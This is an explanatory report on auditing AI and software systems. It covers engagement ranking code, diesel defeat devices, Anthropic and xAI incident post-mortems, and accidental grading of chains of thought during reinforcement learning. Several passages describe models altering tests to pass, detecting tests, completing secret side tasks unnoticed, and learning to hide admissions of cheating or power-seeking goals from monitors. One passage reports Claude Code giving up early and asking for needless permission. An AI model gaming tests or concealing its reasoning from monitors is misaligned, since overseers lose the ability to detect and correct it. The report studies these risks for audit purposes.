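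X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* dates the release to 20 January 2026. xAI writes in its documentation, *X algorithm*, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." Hand-engineered features are inputs that a programmer designed, such as a score for an account's reputation. The new system instead uses a transformer based on Grok, which learns from what each user has liked, shared or replied to. The documentation is X's own account, and Bekavac and Mayer did not audit this version.

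The new system still adds up weighted predictions, and X published the weights in August 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reports that the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. If the weight of a like stayed the same, a reply now counts 10 times as much as a like instead of 27. In the earlier example, post A would score 0.20 and post B 0.21, so B would now rank above A. An auditor can still work out this change from the code and the weights, without access to the model.

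Auditors can learn much less about why the model predicts that a particular user will like a particular post. An auditor could search the 2023 code for a rule that favoured some group of authors, and failing to find one was some evidence that the system had no such rule. In a system that learns from engagement, the absence of a rule is little evidence that the system doesn't favour those authors, because the model may favour them if users with similar histories responded to them.

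To detect such a preference, an auditor has to run the model. *X's Feed Ranking Algorithm*, a post on a developer site, says that the repository includes a small trained version. That would let outsiders try replacement experiments, though the small model's preferences might differ from those of the model X uses.

Code and experiments can also complement each other. Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own research, which found that the feed amplified mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in six of seven countries. That study measured the feed's output. To find the cause, an auditor would compare the selection of posts, the ranking weights and the trained models, but the 2025 release lacks important parts of all three.

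### Emission software in diesel cars

Researchers can still study a program when nobody has released or leaked its source code. Compilation turns the source into machine instructions and usually removes comments and function names. A disassembler makes those instructions readable, and a decompiler tries to reconstruct something closer to the source. Researchers then have to work out what each function does, often by following a known input, such as a sensor reading, through the code.

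Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, used these techniques to study defeat devices, mechanisms that reduce a car's emission controls outside official tests. Volkswagen had admitted to using one in its diesel cars. The researchers examined firmware, the software stored in a car's engine controller, and had technical documents that described many of its functions.

An official emissions test follows a published schedule of speeds, so the distance a car should have covered at each moment is known in advance. Volkswagen's firmware stored pairs of curves that set upper and lower limits on that distance. If the car stayed between the limits, the software treated the drive as a test and kept emissions low. For example, if the limits after 100 seconds were 400 and 600 metres (invented figures), a car that had covered 900 metres would not match the test.

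The researchers built a static analysis tool called CurveDiff to find this mechanism automatically. It disassembled each firmware image, converted the instructions into a simpler form that made data flow easier to follow, and looked for code that compared distance with a pair of stored curves. The researchers could then match the curves to known test schedules. They tested about 900 images and found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, covering eight years of software.

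CurveDiff's findings are only potential cases, because the tool detects the mechanism in the firmware and does not measure exhaust emissions. It also looks for one known design, which uses distance curves. It would not have revealed a different mechanism that the researchers found in a Fiat Chrysler car, which relied on the time since the engine started.

The researchers could trace this behaviour because programmers had written the condition that triggered it as comparisons with stored numerical limits. Many car models used controllers from the same supplier, Bosch, so one search pattern worked on hundreds of firmware images. The published test schedules gave the researchers an independent way to interpret the numbers. An auditor could search an AI product's code in the same way for a router that checks whether a request comes from a test account. But if an AI model had learned to recognise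 tests from the wording of the prompts, the code would contain no such comparison.

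## Developers' reports on faults in serving and product code

Developers can rerun an old version of their system, compare servers and look up which change went live on the day a fault began, while outside readers of the code can't. They publish some of this evidence in post-mortems, which explain the cause of an incident. Anthropic published detailed post-mortems in September 2025 and April 2026, and xAI gave shorter accounts of two incidents in 2025 with its chatbot, Grok.

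### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only when they persisted into late August. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own API (the interface through which other programs call a model) and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Three faults overlapped, each affecting a different part of this system, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause.

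| Fault | Began | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September, new test for unexpected characters |
| Compiler fault in token selection | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both dates) | Wrong tokens, at irregular intervals | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then a different selection method |

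The routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across the servers, which unintentionally misrouted more short requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

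About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Far fewer requests were misrouted on the cloud services, where the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and was less than 0.0004% on Google's.

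The stray Thai characters were a more specific clue. They came from a speed optimisation on the TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Customers who reached Claude through the cloud services didn't have this problem. Such differences help trace a fault, because if the same weights work normally on other servers, the weights alone can't be the cause.

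Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries them on a small group of servers first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

### Why a small fault disappears in the average

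A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to detect a fault in a small share of traffic. Suppose that answers normally fail 2% of the time, and that a routing error raises this to 4% for 0.8% of requests. An auditor compares a sample from before the error with a sample from after it, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of requests needed in each sample is approximately

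n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. Across all traffic, the error raises the failure rate only from 2% to 2.016%.

| Requests in the second sample | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Requests needed per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 2% | 2.016% | 12 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 2% | 2.32% | 32,000 |
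| Misrouted requests only | 2% | 4% | 1,100 |

Mixing in the unaffected requests makes the difference 125 times smaller, and the required sample grows with the square of that factor. The auditor could use a log of which server handled each request to collect 1,100 misrouted requests from a total of about 140,000, but would have to judge 24 million answers without the log.

The auditor may not know in advance that the server matters, and would then also have to compare models, chips, regions and request lengths. Even with 100 such comparisons, and a threshold 100 times stricter to avoid false alarms, the auditor would need only about 2,700 requests per sample. Detailed records of how the system handled each request can therefore be more useful to an auditor than far more answers.

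### A workaround that hid a deeper fault

The compiler fault took the most work to trace. It was in XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, and affected the code that picks each token. Claude uses top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. To find those tokens, the code has to compare probabilities held on different chips, because each model is spread over many chips.

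In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. At this setting the model should always choose that token. The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision, which arose in three steps:

1. Claude's code computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.
2. The part of the TPU that does these calculations works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits. The compiler could therefore speed up the program by converting some operations to fp32, which a setting allowed by default.
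3. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token now worked with slightly different numbers and sometimes disagreed, so the token could drop out.

As an invented example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4005, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation records the highest probability as 0.4005 and a second keeps only tokens that reach that value, the second operation drops the top token because its rounded probability is too low.

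Anthropic first added a workaround for the temperature-zero case. In August 2025 its engineers reproduced the mismatch in a small program and traced it to the compiler setting. They then rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

But the workaround had also been masking a fault in approximate top-k, a fast operation for finding the k most probable tokens. Approximate top-k is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it returned completely wrong results and could omit the most probable token. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

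A short program that isolated the operation revealed where the fault lay. It gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so the code was right and the compiler had translated it incorrectly for the TPU. An auditor who read only the sampling code would have seen a normal call to a standard function. Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient, and reported the fault to the compiler's engineers.

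The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on complaints that matched the fault. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic quickly established that its API and model servers were unaffected, which made the product code around the model the most likely source of the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes.

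The earliest problem came from a deliberate change to Claude Code, which sends the model an effort setting that controls how long it reasons. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Users disliked the trade-off, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. The company reversed the change on 7 April. No tool that looks for faulty code would have flagged the change, because medium was a valid value and the program used it correctly.

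On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every request, so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. The server caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but discards it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided that when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code should remove old reasoning once. The server would have to process the whole conversation again anyway, and removing the reasoning would leave less to process.

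The code instead removed old reasoning on every later turn. After ten further turns, for example, the model's context held all its edits but only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code removed even the reasoning behind the task in progress. The repeated deletions also prevented the server from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

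The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and staff who used the product themselves. It arose from the interaction of Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning feature, so each part could look correct in isolation. It also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a typical short test would never include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was a change to message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

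Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This fits the earlier evidence that model-based reviewers miss problems when they can't see the surrounding code. However, the test covered only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to examine. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms they raised, so the result can't show how often Opus 4.7 would find such a bug in ordinary use.

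### Testing a prompt line by line

The last change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, and the new prompt went live with the model on 16 April.

During the investigation, Anthropic engineers removed individual lines from the prompt, ran a broader set of evaluations on each version, and compared the results with those for the full prompt. In one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

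The strength of this result is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't give the size of the evaluation or state whether 3% means percentage points. By the formula above, an auditor would need about 3,800 separate tasks per version to reliably detect a drop in success rate from 70% to 67%. Running both versions on the same tasks could reduce that number. Running many evaluations also produces false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level. The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both were tested on the same evaluation and some of its quirks may have affected both results.

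Anthropic also wrote that the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might do less harm in a different prompt. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to keep instructions meant for one model from reaching the others.

### Grok's prompts

Both of xAI's incidents involved instructions to Grok's account on X, which replies to users who mention it in a post. On 14 May 2025, the account began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

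xAI did not name the person or disclose how they had changed the chatbot, as *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out. Grok itself told users that its instructions required it to accept the claim as real, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt may be invented. Outsiders were better placed in an earlier incident, in February. Users then found an instruction to ignore sources which said that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction and that the company had removed it.

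In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" had gone live at about 11 pm on 7 July. This code ran before the model and helped prepare its input. The update mistakenly added old instructions to the prompt and stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the account off.

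xAI ran ablations to find which of the old instructions were responsible, and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with extremist posts in the same thread. It deleted the instructions and tested the system again on simulations of the posts that had caused the problem.

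xAI did not publish the number of runs or the rate of extremist replies with and without each line. For such a blatant behaviour, a modest number of runs could be enough to detect a large effect. But the statement doesn't establish whether any of the three lines would have caused it alone.

xAI also maintained that the update was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using the model was affected. If so, the prompt was a necessary part of the cause. That doesn't clear the weights, because another model might have responded to the same lines with harmless jokes. To test this, an auditor could run Grok and a second model, each with and without the three lines, on the posts that had set off the extremist replies. If only Grok with the lines produced such replies, both the prompt and Grok's training would have contributed.

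The following week, xAI reported two related problems in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk. xAI added lines to the prompt to discourage both, and Willison (2025) found the changes in the public repository. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI was also working on a fix to the underlying model to address the searches for Musk's views.

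Outsiders could check little of xAI's account of the "MechaHitler" incident. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of xAI's repository of published prompts. This is consistent with xAI's explanation that the text came from old code elsewhere, but it also means that someone checking the repository every hour would have missed the change. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

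### How the same faults could affect safety

Anthropic's post-mortems concern the quality of answers, and neither reports a safety failure. But the same components are also involved in safety behaviour. For example, the sampling code selects each token of a refusal, as it does for any other answer.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. The model assigns a probability of 97% to a first token that begins a refusal, 2% to one that begins a helpful answer, and 1% to all others. If a fault like the one in approximate top-k removes the most probable token and the code rescales the rest, the chance of starting a helpful answer rises from 2% to 67%. The model might still refuse in the next sentence, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But an audit of only the model's training would miss the cause.

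The caching bug could have removed an agent's safety decision from its context. In the office assistant example, the model's reasoning might include the observation that a sentence on the supplier's page did not come from the user, and a decision to ignore it. If the harness then deleted that reasoning, the sentence would stay in the context without the decision to ignore it. A limit of 25 words between tool calls could also remove remarks warning a user that the agent was about to do something harmful.

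Some evidence suggests that refusals depend on how people reach a model. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web, on the grounds that a score would lend the claim credibility. Through the API, the same model version gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs. The system prompt may be the reason, but several parts of the stack differed between the two conditions, so the experiment can't identify which one mattered. Safety tests run through an API may therefore not reflect how the product most people use behaves.

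### Checking the developers' accounts

Published post-mortems are a poor basis for estimating how often each kind of component fails, because developers choose which incidents to explain in public. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Users had complained publicly about all the incidents described here before the developer explained them, so faults that few people noticed are probably underrepresented. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who warned that in automated work a drop in quality may stay hidden until several tasks later.

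Developers also have a stake in how faults are explained. Many users suspected that Anthropic was reducing quality to save computing power, which the company denies. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that company representatives first attributed the complaints to changes made to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use. Anthropic gave its full account about seven weeks after the first of the three changes. However, both of its post-mortems contain unflattering admissions, along with dates, settings and version numbers that can expose a false claim. For instance, Google's compiler engineers could test the top-k fault themselves.

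The most substantial outside evidence on Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. She also counted the times Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reports that these rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

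InfoQ concludes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates only partly fit. Laurenzo's analysis found that reasoning depth had fallen 67% by the end of February, while the earliest of the three changes came on 4 March. Before the post-mortem appeared, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, offered two other explanations. Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to reason on 9 February, and a separate change had hidden the reasoning from users' stored records, which could make the model appear to reason less. A commenter who claimed to have written the analysis replied that Anthropic was cutting reasoning according to server load. Session files on a user's computer can document a change in behaviour, but they don't contain the server settings that could resolve this dispute.

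Other outside claims are weaker. Nolan cites a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is little evidence that Claude Code had deteriorated. InfoQ also describes a user who said the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, and InfoQ treats the reported improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. Because the script changed five things at once, the improvement can't show the effect of one line in the prompt.

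Repeated external tests can reveal changes a developer has not announced. In late October 2025, Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4 on the web scored an ethnonationalist claim between 10 and 92, with a mean of 33. About two weeks later, all the scores were between 70 and 75. The mean score through the API stayed at 24.8. The researchers attribute the shift to an undocumented configuration change, and note that Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts.

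A change of model could also explain the higher scores. Later that month, the researchers tested a different version, Grok 4 Fast, through the API, and it gave a score of 70 every time. If xAI had started routing web users to that version, the scores they received would have risen even with the same prompt. An auditor would need xAI's routing logs and the prompts it used on those dates to distinguish between the two explanations.

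## Developers' reports on faults in training code

When Anthropic rolled back the faulty changes to its servers, Claude's answers recovered because the weights had never changed. A fault in training code, however, affects the weights, so correcting the code doesn't change how an already trained model behaves. Removing the effect takes further training. Until then, the developer can only compensate elsewhere, for example with a line in the system prompt.

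Testing the effect of training code is also more expensive than testing the effect of a prompt. An auditor can delete a line from a prompt in moments, but measuring the effect of reward code requires training a second model from the same starting point with the corrected code. A large training run may be too expensive to repeat for this purpose alone, which leaves only indirect evidence. Code and stored records can prove a report's claim that a fault existed, but not any claim that the fault changed the model or that the change matters.

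### Why graders should not see the chain of thought

The fault developers have documented best is the accidental exposure of chains of thought to reinforcement learning graders. Developers use the chain of thought to watch for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

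Suppose a coding model cheats on 10% of its tasks, for instance by altering the tests, and admits this in its chain of thought in 80% of those cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning will catch cheating in 8% of tasks. Now suppose a grader also sees the reasoning and gives a low score whenever it mentions cheating. The model can raise its score by cheating less or by admitting it less. If it learns only to admit it less, and admissions fall from 80% of cases to 10%, the monitor will report cheating in 1% of tasks, although the model still cheats on 10%.

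Korbak and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, say that direct optimisation pressure on chains of thought could reduce monitorability, and cite the company's commitment not to apply such pressure to its frontier reasoning models. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Yet both companies have had training code that showed chains of thought to graders.

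### OpenAI's scan of its training runs

OpenAI discovered its own case after building a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and scanning previous runs with it. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, which are complete records of the model's attempts at a task. OpenAI gave an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which published a response titled *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

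After the scan showed that graders had seen the reasoning, OpenAI looked for signs that this had changed the models. It compared the scores of a grader that could see the reasoning with those of one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different prompts, so seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The company reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference in the score. A rerun is the most direct test of whether a training fault changed a model, but OpenAI did not do one for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its monitorability tests so that other developers can use them, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data.

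In separate experiments, OpenAI tested how much reinforcement learning it takes to change a chain of thought. Various amounts did not change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one experiment, the training pressure affected more samples than it had in any of the released models.

### Redwood Research's review

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models after the news. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, which had been plausible. The remaining concern is about small effects that build up over a very long training run.

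One weakness is that the grader comparison can miss small effects. If two blind graders with different prompts disagree in, say, 3% of cases, a further percentage point of disagreement due to the chain of thought could go unnoticed. By the sample-size formula used earlier for misrouted requests, an auditor would need about 5,300 transcripts per comparison to distinguish 4% disagreement from 3%, and about 460,000 to distinguish 3.1% from 3%. As a better measure, Redwood's reviewer suggests the average difference between the rewards with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training.

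The review then describes a hypothetical fault that would pass all of OpenAI's checks. Suppose the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals, while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to know that it is unlikely, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

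The penalised trajectories in this example make up 1.5 in 100,000 of the total (0.1% of 1.5%). The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The smaller share could still be a lot of training. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, which the reviewer offers as a possibility, the penalised part would be 150 million tokens. He thinks that even after scaling down, the affected models may have had more reinforcement learning than those in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. That comparison uses the higher share, so the correction makes it less certain. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

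OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, since most of them applied pressure to more samples than the released models had received. Redwood Research finds the experiments compelling for the properties they tested. But training may change some properties faster than others, and OpenAI did not test whether a model stops making rare admissions of misaligned goals. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that the exposure suppressed such admissions or something similarly concerning.

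He also distinguishes using the chain of thought to monitor a model's actions from using it to assess the model's alignment. Even if the model had learned not to mention its goals, it would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, so monitoring would work about as well as before. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's alignment. Developers might miss a warning sign, and later models trained on this one's outputs could inherit the problem.

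Readers will find OpenAI's account more or less convincing depending on how far they trust the company. Those who assume that the missing information would support OpenAI will find the conclusion very reasonable, and those who ignore claims without published evidence will find it somewhat weaker. The reviewer says the account is "absolutely not convincing" to anyone who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. OpenAI added answers to his most important questions after reading his first draft, so outside review improved the public record even though he did not have access to everything.

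### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released to a small group of customers. A technical error gave reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The reward code sometimes included preference models, which are learned graders.

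The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes two earlier cases. Readers' comments on another copy of the article, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, add two later models and include a quotation that appears to come from the system card for Opus 4.8.

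| Model | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apparently due to unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Opus 4.6, first error | Less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, second error | About 8% of episodes |
| Opus 4.7 (from comments) | 7.8% of episodes |
| Opus 4.8 (from comments) | Much less than Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. This is evidence that the model does not encode hidden information in its wording, but the test can't detect thoughts that the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

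Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and checks whether it can complete the task unnoticed. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The exposure might have contributed, but the same error affected Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview is also much more capable. The increase therefore doesn't measure the error's effect.

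According to the quoted comments on Opus 4.8, the reduction in exposure after Opus 4.7 made no significant difference to stealth rates in SHADE-Arena or to the results of a set of monitorability tests. This is only mild evidence against a large effect, because Anthropic changed other things between the two versions and the newer model may have inherited behaviours from older ones.

Anthropic's risk update describes how a model can inherit the effects of earlier models' training. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An auditor who checked only the reward code for Mythos Preview would miss those incentives.

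### Could Anthropic have caught the error?

Redwood Research argues that the repeated exposures show inadequate processes. After the first error in Opus 4.6, it says, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent another. The article suggests reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of episodes had the fault, the chance of at least one appearing in such a sample would be 99.98%. Random sampling works much less well for rarer faults:

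| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The first error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, so a small random check would almost certainly have missed it. The article recommends extra checks on the last part of training, because the affected samples were concentrated there and may have had more influence.

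It also proposes changing only the chain of thought in a trajectory and running the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning has influenced the reward. This ablation of the reward code's input needs no new training. The sampling check, by contrast, can find reward code that receives the reasoning even if the code ignores it. A developer could automate both checks and run them on each new training task before using it.

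Redwood Research estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the error and a couple of person-weeks to build a reasonably reliable process for catching such faults. These are outsiders' guesses. Redwood also suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams at Anthropic may have been building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking that every task kept the reasoning hidden.

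One commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* objected that the exposure should have had no effect. They argued that the reward in office tasks or computer use depends on whether the model finished the task, so the grader need not consider the model's reasoning. Others replied that a grader may also apply general rules of conduct, and that even one that checks only task completion might penalise a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's statement that preference models were given some of the text supports the replies. But if the rest of the reward code only checked a file or an answer, the objection could be right for many of the 8% of episodes.

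In the risk update, Anthropic writes that the errors it found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security don't pose significant risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but reflect a standard of rigour that would be too low for more capable models. It also says that monitoring a model's reasoning isn't generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview relied little on the chain of thought, and doesn't regard the incidents as typical of the company's safety work.

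The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free from optimisation, because its models would describe their intention to misbehave and staff were reportedly working to prevent such optimisation. But OpenAI later found in a scan that some of its graders had seen the reasoning. Neither the models' outputs nor what outsiders had heard about the company's practices had revealed the fault.

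Both of Redwood's articles also warn that accidental exposure is not the only threat to monitorability. A model may learn to write cleaner reasoning from earlier models' transcripts. Rewards for its final answers can also affect its written reasoning, even when no grader sees that text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mostly because of such indirect pressure. Auditors could therefore confirm that no grader sees the chain of thought without showing that it fully describes the model's reasoning.

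### New rules for training runs

In September 2026, after security incidents involving its agents, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include a rule that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. They also call for cleaner training datasets, with manual review, and for storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. An auditor could use these transcripts to check what happened in a training run, even if the code had since changed.

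The proposal describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required them in industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in nuclear power or aviation. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and evaluated monitorability during training and before deployment. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before external release.

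Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If this becomes a condition for building more powerful models, developers will need tests that can detect small losses of monitorability. A model that had learned only to omit rare admissions, as in Redwood's hypothetical example, might pass the existing tests.

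### Where the goblins came from

Reward code can also cause unwanted behaviour when it works as its programmers intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI traced it through several layers of the stack.

The first clue came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's outputs for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed mentions of creatures asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The outputs had changed, but the cause could have been anything from the training data to the topics users asked about.

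After the release of GPT-5.4, which mentioned the creatures even more often, OpenAI broke the counts down by product setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one included instructions to use playful language. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the tendency, because mentions had increased from one model to the next.

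OpenAI next used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. Comparing outputs within a task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result, since some tasks, such as answering questions about folklore, naturally produce more mentions of goblins. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

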